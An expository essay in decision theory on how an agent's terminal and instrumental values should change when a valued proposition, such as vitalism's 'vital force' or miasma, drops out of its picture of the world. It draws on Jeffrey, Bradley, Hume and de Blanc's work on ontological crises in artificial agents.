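# Terminal and instrumental valuing when a valued proposition is eliminated

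## What does it mean for a valued proposition to be eliminated?

A physician trained by vitalists believes that living bodies differ from dead matter because a vital force runs through them. She thinks disease comes from a disturbance of this force, and much of her work is protecting it. She values a strong vital force in her patients much as other physicians value a sound heart. Then she studies more chemistry and physiology and concludes that no one has a vital force. (Nearly all biologists had reached the same conclusion by about 1930.) She still wants to do well by her patients, but she now believes that one of the things she wanted for them doesn't exist.

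What the physician should want next is a question for decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should combine to guide choice. The usual examples in that field involve a milder change, in which an agent learns that something she could already describe is more or less likely than she had thought. The physician, however, wanted something that has no place in her new picture of the world. A believer who sought God's favour and then stops believing in God is in the same position. So, perhaps, is a machine whose designers defined its goal in terms of a model that the machine has since replaced.

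### Propositions, belief and desirability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists commonly follow everyday speech and treat preferences as being between bundles of goods, such as wood, bricks or money, while most philosophers treat them as being between propositions. The entry gives a good reason to side with the philosophers. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a house or build one, so she cares about how things turn out, which a proposition can describe.

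A proposition is a way the world might be, such as that it rains tonight or that the patient recovers, and it can be true or false. Philosophers often identify a proposition with a set of possible worlds, where a world is a possibility specific enough to settle every question the agent can raise. "The patient recovers" is then the set of all worlds in which the patient recovers.

The propositions that an agent can consider form an algebra, which means that combining them with "and", "or" or "not" always gives another proposition she can consider. If the physician can consider that the vital force is strong and that the patient recovers, she can also consider that both hold, that at least one holds, and that either fails. As a result, a proposition cannot be removed from an algebra on its own. If she dropped "the vital force is strong" but kept both "the vital force is strong and the patient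 recovers" and "the vital force is strong and the patient dies", joining those two with "or" would give the dropped proposition again.

In the decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, an agent has two attitudes to propositions. They are degree of belief, written P, which lies between 0 and 1, and desirability, written v, which measures how good it would be to learn that the proposition is true. Acts are propositions too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that they are special only in that the agent has the power to make them true.

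Desirability works by averaging. Split a proposition A into ways it could be true, A₁ to Aₙ, which exclude one another and between them cover every case. Then:

v(A) = v(A₁) · P(A₁ | A) + … + v(Aₙ) · P(Aₙ | A)

Here P(A₁ | A) is the agent's degree of belief in A₁ on the supposition that A is true. Suppose the physician assigns recovery a desirability of 10 and death a desirability of 0, whatever the state of the vital force. She thinks a patient has an 80% chance of recovering if the vital force is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. The desirability of a strong vital force is then 10 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 8, and that of a weak one is 10 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 3. Learning that the vital force is strong is therefore better news, by 5 points, than learning that it is weak.

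An average cannot lie above its highest term or below its lowest, so no proposition is better than every way in which it might come true, or worse than every way. Jeffrey's theory makes this a condition of rationality. The formula does not fix where the splitting ends. "Strong, and the patient recovers" has more specific versions (a quick recovery, a slow one), and the physician can average over those as well. The number 8 also does not show how it was reached, since another physician, who loved the vital force for itself and cared nothing for recovery, might also put it at 8.

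Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions she considers possible, meaning those she gives a probability above 0. A proposition with probability 0 therefore has no desirability, high or low.

### Refinement and elimination

Most learning leaves an agent's existing desires in place. Suppose the physician has always divided people into the healthy and the unhealthy, and then learns about immunity. "Healthy" now divides into "healthy and immune to smallpox" and "healthy but not immune". This is called refinement, in which a proposition splits into more specific ones and the agent keeps the original. If she valued health at 10 and sees no reason to revise that, the values she gives the two new propositions, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10. So if she values being healthy and immune above 10, she must value being healthy but not immune below 10. Her old value limits the new ones,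 but many pairs of values would fit, so she still has to choose among them.

Elimination is the loss of a proposition from the algebra because the new picture of the world has no place for it. Nothing in the physician's new algebra has to average out to 8. The number belonged to a proposition that she can no longer use to sort one possibility from another. (A theory can bring this about by deleting the worlds where the proposition was true, or by keeping them and no longer telling them apart from the rest.)

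Eliminating a valued proposition is different from ordinary bad news, though the two are easy to confuse. When the physician hears that a particular patient has a weak vital force, only the desirability of the situation changes, dropping from 8 to 3. She still knows what to hope for and can look for a tonic. When she concludes that nobody has a vital force, there is no tonic to look for, and neither "weak" nor "strong" describes anything.

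She also can't rescue the old value by attending to her own state of mind. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay on what it would take for an AI system to learn human values, gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants the ghosts actually to be happy, so if there are no ghosts, believing that they are happy gives the person nothing of what they wanted. Wentworth attributes the difficulty to the fact that people mostly value things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, rather than raw sense data. Any inferred thing might turn out not to exist, but the risk is much greater for some than for others. Trees form a pattern that appears all over the Earth, and Wentworth expects that even an alien with a radically different picture of the world would recognise it. There is no such pattern behind ghosts, and there doesn't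 seem to have been much of one behind the vital force.

### When it is unclear whether anything was lost

Even the vital force is a less clear case than it looks. Philosophers have argued at length about a related question, whether a mature science of the brain would show that there are no beliefs or sensations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* traces that argument through Steven Savitt's 1974 distinction between conservative and radical changes of theory. Light is an example of conservative change, because physicists revised nearly everything that people had thought about it and identified it with a form of electromagnetic radiation, but didn't conclude that it doesn't exist. The change was radical for demons. Nothing in the modern account of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit, so psychiatrists stopped believing in demons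 instead of identifying them with something else.

Someone who cared about appeasing demons lost the object of her care when science eliminated demons, whereas someone who loved the light in her studio lost nothing when physics explained light. But people can describe the same change of theory either as eliminating a thing or as explaining what it is. In 1965, Richard Rorty seemed to hold both that there are no sensations and that sensations are nothing but brain processes. William Lycan and George Pappas objected in 1972 that a philosopher must choose between saying that the word "sensation" refers to nothing real and saying that it refers to a brain state that people had misdescribed. W. V. O. Quine had already suggested in 1960 that this is not a real choice.

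Vitalists differed in whether their vital force corresponded to anything real. Samuel Hahnemann, the founder of homeopathy, wrote of a spirit-like power that animates the body, and physiology contains nothing of that sort. Johann Friedrich Blumenbach cut up freshwater hydra, saw the missing parts grow back, and inferred a "formative drive" in living matter, though he warned that the name only labelled a power and did not explain it. Because the regrowth was real, a physician who took her idea of the vital force from Blumenbach may have been valuing something real under a poor description, and she can carry on valuing it under a better one. If she took it from Hahnemann, she probably can't. If Quine is right, there are cases in between where no fact settles whether she valued something real under a poor description or something that never existed. That seems plausible for some uses of "vital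 force", but much less so for demons.

A science can also drop a word that people still use to describe the world. Botanists have no use for the category of weeds, which depends on what a gardener dislikes and cuts across the natural kinds of plant. But the gardener still believes there are weeds in the flower bed and can still want them gone. A proposition counts as eliminated only when the agent can no longer fit it into her own picture of the world, not merely when her scientific textbooks leave it out.

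### Valuing as a means and valuing for its own sake

The physician who put recovery at 10 and death at 0 wanted a strong vital force because of what she thought it would do. This is instrumental valuing, which means valuing something only for the further outcomes one believes it will secure. Terminal valuing means valuing something for its own sake. The distinction is much older than computers, but the version common in writing on AI owes a good deal to *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). In its example, a man wants to give his sister penicillin only because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he expected it to harm her, he would fight to keep it away from her. He also wants her to live, and that desire doesn't depend on what he expects her survival to lead to.

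Yudkowsky first defines instrumental values as "desirable strictly conditional on their anticipated consequences" and terminal values as desirable without any such condition. He immediately saw a problem with these definitions. If saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, the man would, with great sorrow, withhold the drug, but that doesn't mean he wanted her alive only as a means of keeping the Earth intact. *Terminal vs instrumental*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, handles this case better by defining a terminal preference as one that the agent derives "locally", without looking to further consequences. Under this definition, the sister's life counts in its own right, but the destruction of the Earth also counts and outweighs it.

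Yudkowsky sketches a small decision system to make the difference exact. Outcomes have utilities, which are 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. Actions have only expected utilities, which the system computes from each outcome's utility and its probability given the action. The sister has a 90% chance of survival with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and not giving it has an expected utility of 0.3. Utility and expected utility are both numbers, but he treats them as different types, in the programming sense, with no conversion between them.

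The bare version of this system has no instrumental values, because every action leads straight to an outcome. They return once the system represents chains of causes. If a state B tends to bring about C however one arrives at B, a planner who wants C can save effort by aiming for B first. Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as only this shortcut in calculation, which a planner should discard wherever the regularity fails. For example, someone who needs to get into a car to drive to the shops wouldn't tear the door off with a steam shovel, even though that would also get them into the car. So the instrumental values of an agent with fixed utilities depend entirely on its factual beliefs. If the man becomes convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, he stops wanting it without any change in what he ultimately cares about.

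Jeffrey's theory has no such division into types. Penicillin and survival are both propositions with desirabilities, and a proposition's desirability alone doesn't determine whether it is a means or an end. One test in the physician's case is whether the vital force would still matter to her with recovery held fixed, and it would not. A colleague who still wanted two patients to have a stronger vital force, even if both were certain to recover, would value it at least partly for itself. Many people value one thing in both ways at once, and some valuing fits neither description well.

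The distinction also affects how to classify the physician's change. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) distinguishes between changes that come from learning about the world and changes in what a person fundamentally wants, as when a child who hoped to be a firefighter grows up to prefer tax accountancy. The physician's change started with learning. But if she valued the vital force for itself, she did not learn a better way to get it, and her fundamental desire lost its object without her growing tired of it.

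### Ontological crises

The name for this predicament, an "ontological crisis", comes from Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc uses "ontology" for an agent's model of its environment, and considers an agent whose goal refers to the states or objects in that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the old goal may have no definite meaning in the new terms, in which case the agent cannot plan until something resolves this.

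The paper's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers have specified through the movement of atoms. If the agent is given a quantum model, it may find no atoms in that model to track. This is closer to the case of light than to that of demons, since physicists who accept quantum mechanics still measure temperature. But the agent can't apply its goal, because nobody has told it how the old description connects with the new one. De Blanc proposed a way to translate the goal from one model to the other. He also considered defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. He found that unsatisfactory for roughly the reason that applies to ghosts, because the designers care about what happens in the environment and a signal inside the agent is only a proxy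 for it.

De Blanc remarked that humans face such crises too. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as the clear human example, in which goals that came from a religious view of life stop making sense and the person has to rebuild their preferences to fit the new view.

According to one argument, the effect of eliminating a valued proposition depends on how the agent valued it. If the agent valued it only as a means, its value passes to the outcomes the agent believed it would secure. If the agent valued it for its own sake, there is no further outcome for the value to pass to.

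## How does a decision theory remove a proposition?

Whether that argument works depends partly on how removing a proposition affects the agent's other beliefs and desires. She can rule the proposition out, by deleting the worlds where it is true, or drop the distinction, by keeping those worlds but no longer telling them apart from the rest. Two agents who start with the same beliefs can end up with quite different ones if one rules the proposition out and the other drops the distinction.

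### Deleting worlds and merging them

The paper *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* gives a simple example of ruling something out. Someone is unsure whether a friend, Jan, is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learns for certain that Jan isn't a conservative. Suppose their probabilities for the three were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Under conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule, they delete the last possibility and scale up the other two probabilities until they add up to 1, keeping the ratio between them. That gives 0.4 for liberal and 0.6 for centrist.

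Suppose the person learns instead that "centrist" and "conservative" are two names for supporters of the same party. This rules out nothing about Jan, so there is no possibility to delete. The person merges the two and adds their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.5, to get 0.8. The probability that Jan is a liberal stays at 0.2, whereas it doubled in the first story.

Desirabilities behave differently too. When an agent rules out a possibility, whatever value she gave it goes with it. When she merges two possibilities, the merged one takes the average of their old values, weighted by probability, as Jeffrey's formula requires. (An agent can also keep a proposition but give it probability zero, which leaves its desirability undefined.)

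The philosopher Richard Bradley faces the same choice in the reverse case, where an agent gains a possibility. In his example, someone has carefully studied two racehorses, Speedy and Steady, and hears at the last minute that a third horse is running. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, holds that Speedy's chance of winning relative to Steady's should stay the same, because the news gives no reason to change it.

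The philosopher Anna Mahtani objected that one can often describe a new possibility in two ways. Suppose an agent who recognised only L and R becomes aware of M. If M is a further possibility alongside L and R, then the ratio of L's probability to R's should stay the same. But one can also describe M as splitting "not L", which used to contain only R, into R and M. On that description, the ratio between L and "not L" should stay the same. Both ratios can stay fixed only if M has probability zero. Bradley accepts the objection. Following Joe Roussos, he answers that the agent must first decide which new possibilities correspond to which old ones, and he grants that the theory still needs a fuller account of how to decide.

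Removing M raises the same problem. It rules M out if M was a separate alternative to L and R, but drops a distinction if M came from splitting R. We can't tell from the arithmetic which description is right, because that depends on what the agent has discovered.

The physician has some reason to use either method. The force she imagined in her patients doesn't exist, which is a reason to delete the worlds that contain it. But the patients she called "strong" are still there, and it would be strange for her to conclude that such people are impossible. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* describes growing awareness as an increase in one's capacity of discernment, so dropping a distinction would be a loss of discernment. That fits her algebra, which now contains fewer distinctions, but it is an odd way to describe someone who has just learned a lot of chemistry. She would reply that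 she was never discerning anything when she sorted patients by their vital force.

### Bradley's rule for a smaller domain

In *Changing Your Mind*, a chapter of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2017) allows an agent's attitudes to come to cover fewer prospects than before, for instance because she forgets some. As Strohmaier and Messerli summarise his rule for this, the agent's new attitudes should be her old ones conditional on what remains. The physician remembers the vital force and thinks it was a mistake, so applying the rule to her extends it beyond forgetting, although it is the natural rule to try.

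Conditional probability is familiar, but the rule also needs a conditional version of desirability. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, defines it like this:

v(X given A) = v(A and X) − v(A) + v(T)

T is the tautology, a proposition true in every world, such as "it will rain or it won't". An agent who learns T gains no new information, so v(T) is the value of the agent's current situation, averaged over every way the agent thinks the world might be. Many writers set v(T) to 0, but the formula works with any value.

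The formula is based on the idea that the value of a piece of news depends on what one already knows. In Bradley's example, hearing that there will be a picnic and that it will be sunny is better than the two pieces of news would suggest separately, because each improves the other. The value of the joint news is the value of hearing that it will be sunny plus the value of hearing about the picnic when one already knows it will be sunny. Rearranging this gives the formula. Bradley also offers a rough argument from trade. If an agent priced the package differently from the sum of those two parts, someone could make a sure profit by selling her whichever she overpriced and buying back the other. He admits that people can't easily buy and sell truths.

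Another of his examples illustrates the formula. A dinner guest prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. Suppose she values white with fish at 10, red with fish at 6, red with meat at 6 and white with meat at 2, and thinks all four combinations are equally likely. Then v(T) is 6, and so are the desirabilities of bringing white and of bringing red, so she is indifferent between them. She phones and learns that the hosts are serving fish. The desirability of fish was 8, so white is now worth 10 − 8 + 6 = 8 and red is worth 6 − 8 + 6 = 4.

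Both values fell by 2, so the gap between them is still 4, as it was between white with fish and red with fish. The same holds for any two surviving worlds. If a world w survives, A is true in w, so "A and w" is just w, and its new desirability is v(w) − v(A) + v(T). The last two terms are the same for every surviving world and cancel when two are compared, so the order of the surviving worlds and the distances between them do not change. The ranking of less specific propositions can change, as it did for white and red wine, because their desirabilities are averages over worlds and some of those worlds have been eliminated.

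So Bradley's rule is a rule for ruling out worlds, where A is the proposition that one of the remaining worlds is actual. When an agent only drops a distinction, she loses no worlds, so A is T. The formula then gives v(X), so every proposition she can still express keeps its old desirability.

James M. Joyce, another decision theorist, uses a simpler formula, in which the desirability of X given A is just v(A and X). The dinner guest would then put white at 10 and red at 6 after the phone call. Joyce and Bradley have argued for years over which formula better captures what it is to suppose something true, but for a fixed A the two differ only by a constant. They rank the surviving worlds in the same order with the same distances between them, so the choice of formula doesn't affect what the guest should now choose. It does matter if one wants the numbers to show whether the discovery was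 good news. The guest's average rises from 6 to 8 with Joyce's formula when she hears about the fish, but stays at 6 with Bradley's.

The dinner example doesn't show one drawback of ruling something out, which is that the agent may not be able to undo it. Bradley points out that an agent can undo this kind of revision as long as every possibility keeps a probability above zero. Deletion doesn't meet that condition. If the physician went back to vitalism in old age, she couldn't recover what a strong vital force used to be worth to her from her new probabilities and desirabilities. She would have to remember it in some other way or work it out again.

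### Two physicians who look alike

We can compare the operations with a small example. From here on, P stands for the proposition that the patient's vital force is strong, H for the proposition that the patient is healthy, and pr for degree of belief. The numbers are illustrative and differ slightly from the physician's earlier ones. Agent One cares only about health, and Agent Two cares only about the vital force.

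| World | Probability | Value to Agent One | Value to Agent Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and H | 0.45 | 10 | 10 |
| P and not-H | 0.05 | 0 | 10 |
| not-P and H | 0.15 | 10 | 0 |
| not-P and not-H | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents think that a patient with a strong vital force has a 90% chance of being healthy (0.45 out of 0.50) and that other patients have a 30% chance (0.15 out of 0.50). So for Agent One, P has a desirability of 9 and not-P has a desirability of 3. For Agent Two, who values P directly, the desirabilities are 10 and 0.

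The roles are reversed for health. Agent One assigns 10 to H and 0 to not-H. Agent Two does not value health in itself, but the probability that the vital force is strong is 3/4 given H and 1/8 given not-H, so Agent Two assigns 7.5 to H and 1.25 to not-H.

| Desirability before the discovery | P | not-P | H | not-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent One | 9 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent Two | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 1.25 |

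Before the discovery, both agents prefer P to not-P and H to not-H. Someone who watched them choose a tonic, or heard them react to news of a patient's recovery, would have trouble telling them apart. Their values differ only in the two mixed worlds, where a patient has one good without the other. If they had to choose between P without H and H without P, Agent One would take the healthy patient with the weak vital force, and Agent Two would take the sick patient with the strong one. Those two worlds have a combined probability of only 0.2, so the agents might go a long time without facing such a choice.

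### What ruling out does to beliefs

Four worlds make sixteen propositions, because every set of worlds is a proposition. Removing P leaves two possibilities, a healthy patient and an unhealthy one, and so four propositions: H, not-H, the tautology and the contradiction. The algebra has this structure whether an agent rules P out or stops distinguishing P from not-P, but the probabilities differ between the two cases.

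If the agents drop the distinction, they merge the two healthy worlds and add 0.45 to 0.15, so the probability of H stays at 0.6. If they rule P out, they delete the first two rows of the table. The remaining probabilities, 0.15 and 0.35, scale up to 0.3 and 0.7, so the probability of H falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

This is a serious defect in Bradley's rule. Suppose the physician got the 0.6 by examining all 100 patients in a ward and finding 60 healthy. She then reads a chemistry book and gives up the vital force. Under the rule, she should now expect only 30 healthy patients and order 70 beds for the sick instead of 40. But no patient has fallen ill, and her count is still as good as it was before she read the book.

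The problem is the 30% estimate. Because she believed that a weak vital force makes people ill, she estimated that 30% of people with a weak vital force are healthy. The rule applies this estimate to everybody, as though she had learned that all her patients had a weak vital force. But she learned that health had never depended on a vital force, so she no longer has her reason for the estimate.

According to Bradley, conditioning on A is the correct way to revise one's beliefs only if one becomes certain of A and all one's probabilities given A stay the same. He calls the second requirement rigidity. It usually holds when A covers everything the agent has learned, as when the dinner guest hears about the fish. The physician's case violates it because she learned both not-P and that her theory of disease was wrong, so her probability of health given not-P should not have stayed at 0.3.

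She therefore has to repair her beliefs separately. One method is what Bradley calls Adams conditioning, after the philosopher Ernest Adams. It changes what one expects given some proposition while holding fixed the probability of the proposition itself. In Bradley's example, someone told him that a magpie with young in the nest may dive-bomb an intruder. This raised his probability of an attack given that there were young, but gave him no reason to change his probability that there were young.

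The physician can hold H fixed in the same way. When she becomes certain of not-P given that the patient is healthy, the formula is:

new pr(X) = pr(X | H and not-P) · pr(H) + pr(X | not-H) · pr(not-H)

This moves the 0.45 from the world with P and H to the world with H and not-P, which now has 0.6. Doing the same among the sick moves the remaining 0.05 from the world with P and not-H to the world with neither, which now has 0.4. She can then delete the two empty worlds without changing her estimate of how many patients are healthy. Her probabilities now match those she would have had from dropping the distinction between P and not-P. Her desirabilities may still differ, because merging gives each new world an average of two old values, while deletion preserves the relative values of the worlds that remain.

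"Always keep the probability of H" would be a bad general rule. Suppose the physician had never examined the ward, but had assumed that half of all people have a strong vital force and calculated the 0.6 from her theory, as 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3. Then the chemistry book has undermined the 0.6 as well as the 0.3, and she has no good estimate until she examines the ward. Bradley advises elsewhere that an agent shouldn't revise an attitude unless she has learned something that gives her a reason to. That seems right, but applying it requires knowing what each of her beliefs rested on, which the table doesn't show. Bradley regards the various forms of conditioning as tools for judgement, not as rules that apply everywhere.

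Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, makes a similar separation for agents who become aware of a new possibility. They first revise the set of possibilities, then work out how to extend their beliefs over it. Elimination seems to call for the same two steps. Bradley's rule for a smaller domain combines them, which does no harm when the lost proposition had little to do with the agent's other beliefs. It does a good deal of harm in the physician's case, because the vital force was central to her theory of health.

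### Why results about refinement don't carry over

Some recent work in the same framework concerns agents who come to see their own values more clearly, but it doesn't cover elimination. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, start with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first, each thinks that whatever one gains, the other must lose. On reflection, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the zest. "Divide the orange" turns out to include one division that suits both and another that suits neither.

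London and Mohseni prove that an agent should expect to gain from this kind of reflection. Suppose the best act open to her has a desirability of 5, and she then notices that she could carry it out in two equally likely ways, one worth 8 and the other worth 2. She can now choose the better way and get 8 instead of the average of 5. As long as she is uncertain beforehand about what she will find, she should expect her best option after reflecting to be strictly better than her best option now.

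The proof relies on the principle that the value an agent now assigns to an act must equal the value she expects to assign to it after reflection. She may suspect that she will change her mind, as long as she doesn't expect reflection to raise or lower the act's value on average. This is a reasonable demand on someone who will still be able to describe the act afterwards. But an agent who is about to lose P will have no later value for P, so there is nothing for her present value to match.

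London and Mohseni also assume that the agent doesn't expect reflection to show that the act she is examining is impossible or certain. Ruling out P violates that assumption by making P impossible. Dropping the distinction doesn't fit their set-up either, because refinement only adds propositions to the algebra. The arborist can still talk about dividing the orange after she notices there are two ways to do it. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover elimination.

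If being able to tell two versions of an act apart is worth 3 points, then losing that ability means losing 3 points, provided the difference is real and the agent can act on it. A physician who followed Blumenbach, and whose talk of vital force tracked something real about how bodies regrow, might lose useful options if she merged her categories. But if the force never existed, she never had the option of strengthening it. By her old desirabilities, giving up that option would still count as a loss, even though she could never have used it.

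## If the lost proposition was only a means, where does its value go?

The physician who wanted a strong vital force only for the sake of her patients' health seems to have an easy way forward. She can go on caring about their health and look for other ways to protect it. The reasoning behind this has three premises:

1. P, the proposition she has lost, got all its value from outcomes that she believed it would help to secure.
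2. Those outcomes are still in her new algebra, so she can still desire them.
3. She can form new beliefs about how to secure them.

If all three are true, she still has a goal and a way to choose between actions. But any of them could be false, and the premise about where P got its value is too vague to check as stated.

### A test for valuing something only as a means

An agent who values P only as a means should be indifferent to it once the outcome is fixed, as the physician was with recovery. Writing O for an outcome, this means:

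v(P and O) = v(not-P and O), for every outcome O

Agent One, who cares only about health, passes this test, and Agent Two, who cares only about the vital force, fails it.

When an agent passes, we can also work out where P's desirability came from. The desirability of O is an average of v(P and O) and v(not-P and O), so if those two are equal, both are equal to v(O). Jeffrey's formula then becomes:

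v(P) = v(O₁) · pr(O₁ | P) + … + v(Oₙ) · pr(Oₙ | P)

Every number on the right is either the desirability of an outcome or a degree of belief, and there is no separate term for wanting P. Agent One prefers P to not-P by 9 − 3 = 6 points. This is because she prefers health to sickness by 10 points and thinks the vital force raises the chance of health by 0.6, and 10 × 0.6 = 6. If she came to believe that the vital force makes no difference to health, the 6 points would fall to 0, but she would care about health as much as before.

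The outcomes have to be specific enough for the test to work. Suppose a third physician values robust health at 12 and frail health at 8. She thinks that three quarters of healthy patients with a strong vital force are robust, but only a quarter of healthy patients with a weak one. Then v(P and H) is 11 and v(not-P and H) is 9, so she seems to value the vital force for itself. But the difference arises only because "healthy" covers two outcomes that she values differently, and it disappears if we split H into robust and frail health. The outcomes can also be too specific. If she defined health as having a strong vital force, there would be no healthy patients without one, and so nothing to compare.

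The same problem comes up when an agent is certain that P is the only route to O. A believer who is certain that nobody is saved without God's grace gives "saved without grace" a probability of 0, so it has no desirability to compare. Strohmaier and Messerli offer a different criterion that still works here. They count a preference as fundamental if no other preference, together with the agent's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. If the believer says that she wants grace in order to be saved, her desire for grace isn't fundamental, even though she is certain that she can't be saved without it. But applying this criterion requires knowing how her desires depend on one another, which can't be worked out from her desirabilities alone.

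The formula also covers things that an agent values only as signs of a good outcome, since pr(O | P) can be high even when P does not cause O.

Some people will fail the test only slightly. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a citizen who prefers democracy for its own sake and also because she thinks it is better at fighting corruption. A physician could similarly value health as Agent One does but add 2 points for a strong vital force, whatever the patient's health. She would prefer P to not-P by 8 points, and the argument accounts for 6 of them but not the other 2. The points are harder to separate if she adds the 2 only for healthy patients. The difference is then 7.8, and the extra 1.8 is the 2 points multiplied by the 90% chance of health given a strong vital force. That 1.8 depends on both her liking for the vital force and her false belief about what it does.

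### Agent One after the discovery

If Agent One rules P out, Joyce's formula leaves health at 10 and sickness at 0, while Bradley's adds 6 − 3 = 3 points to each, giving 13 and 3. If she drops the distinction instead, she again gets 10 and 0. In every case, health is worth 10 points more than sickness, as it was before she opened the chemistry book.

Health had its full value all along. She calculated the 9 points that she gave to P from the value of health and her beliefs about what the vital force does, so they were never a separate stock of value that now has to be reassigned. It is therefore misleading to say that she reallocates P's value to health. Health's 3-point gain, to 13, is not value transferred from the vital force either, since sickness gained the same 3 points.

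The discovery does change how much her actions are worth. Suppose she used to think that a tonic gave a patient a 90% chance of a strong vital force, compared with 50% without it. The chance of health with the tonic was then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, so giving it was worth 8.4, while doing nothing was worth 6. After the discovery, once she has repaired her beliefs, she still expects 60% of untreated patients to be healthy. The tonic is now worth 6 as well, assuming that the vital force was her only reason to expect it to have any effect. Her reading also persuades her that boiling the ward's water would raise the chance of health to 75%, so boiling it is now worth 7.5.

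The tonic has lost 2.4 points and boiling the water has gained 1.5. These numbers don't have to match, because no fixed quantity of value is moving from one to the other. She might have found a much better treatment than the tonic had seemed to be, or none at all.

### Hume and Harsanyi on desires that rest on false beliefs

The idea that a desire for a means should lapse when the belief behind it turns out to be false is old. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the mistake is strictly in the belief and not in the desire. In his example, he longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and the longing stops if someone convinces him that it doesn't. Likewise,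 when he wills an action as a means, his willing is "only secondary", and he becomes indifferent to the action as soon as he learns that it won't have the effect he wanted.

Hume's account of how such desires arise also fits Agent One. He thought that desire begins with the prospect of pleasure or pain and extends to whatever reasoning identifies as the causes of that pleasure or pain. If the reasoning changes, the desire extends to different causes, but its starting point stays the same.

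Hume also noticed that some desires lapse in this way even though they aren't desires for a means. A rich man who enjoys hunting partridges gets no satisfaction from shooting crows, because he considers crows useless for the table. But he isn't hunting for the meat either, since he overlooks profits ten times as large in other parts of his life. Hume explains that the pleasure comes from the activity, and that the hunter needs the idea of a useful prize to keep his attention on it. If he learned that partridges were poisonous, he would probably stop hunting them, but a delivery of beef wouldn't make up for what he had lost. So even if someone would stop wanting P once she no longer believed in its effects, she may not have wanted P only for those effects. The formal test gives the right result for the hunter, because he would still prefer to have hunted if he got the same dinner either way.

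The economist John Harsanyi makes a similar point about preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992). His example is Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A would treat it best, but Ron prefers B, which would be useless, because he wrongly thinks B is the best treatment. Harsanyi calls this a mistaken preference. Ron's informed preference, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A. Correcting his mistake changes which medicine he wants but not his wish to recover. Ron can replace B with A, whereas the physician may have nothing to replace the tonic with.

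Harsanyi disagreed with Hume about how far facts can affect desires. On his reading of Hume, reason only finds means to ends that the passions have already set. Harsanyi thought reason also suggests which ends are worth pursuing, because a person who wants something for its own sake wants it for qualities she believes it has. Someone might go to a concert partly for the quality of the music and partly for the chance to meet friends, and she could be wrong about either. If Harsanyi is right, a desire that depends on a false belief isn't necessarily a desire for a means.

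### Foul air and cholera

Miasma theory is a historical case in which people lost something they had valued as a means. Halliday (2001), in *Death and miasma in Victorian London*, describes how doctors for much of the nineteenth century generally believed that most diseases came from inhaling air corrupted by sewage, corpses or other rotting matter. Cholera struck Britain repeatedly between 1831 and 1866, and in an 1842 report the reformer Edwin Chadwick argued for better house drainage to remove noxious smells. For someone who held this view, P could be "the air is free of miasma" and O could be "few people die of cholera".

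Officials acted on the theory. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes a period in the 1840s and 1850s when towns banned cesspits and sent refuse straight into the rivers. Much of London's drinking water came from the Thames. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) points out that the sewers reformers built to get rid of miasma helped to spread cholera. An official who cared only about preventing cholera would have approved of these sewers until he learned how the disease spreads, and would then have wanted to stop them emptying into the drinking water. His view of cholera deaths needn't have changed. His view of the sewers would have changed more than the physician's view of the tonic, because the tonic was only useless, while the sewers did harm.

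Florence Nightingale redirected her efforts in this way. She grew up with miasma theory, and in *Notes on Hospitals* she denied that there was any proof of contagion. According to Jimenez and colleagues, she reduced infections in hospitals through hygiene, ventilation and more space between beds. She later accepted germ theory before many physicians did, and in 1882 she recommended that nurses always have chlorinated soda for handwashing, since it might destroy germs. She seems to have kept her aim of protecting patients when she changed theories, and she found a new way to pursue it.

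For London's officials the change was slower, partly because they lacked the evidence to form new beliefs. In 1849 the doctor John Snow published his view that cholera spreads through water. But the official statistics on cholera deaths recorded only what miasma theory made relevant, such as the height of the land, since people thought miasma stayed close to the ground. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* credits William Farr, who published the weekly lists of deaths, with adding the victims' source of water in 1853. The physician could have the same difficulty if her notes sort patients by the strength of their vital force and don't record what they drank.

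Some of the resistance came more from motives than from evidence. The reformers had staked their prestige on the sewers, and Jimenez and colleagues think this gave them a strong incentive to reject Snow's view. Hume's remark that passions yield to reason "without any opposition" as soon as we see our mistake looks too optimistic here. But reputation was also an outcome the reformers wanted, and it depended on miasma theory being true. Someone can value P purely as a means to several outcomes and find, after losing it, that she can achieve only some of them in other ways.

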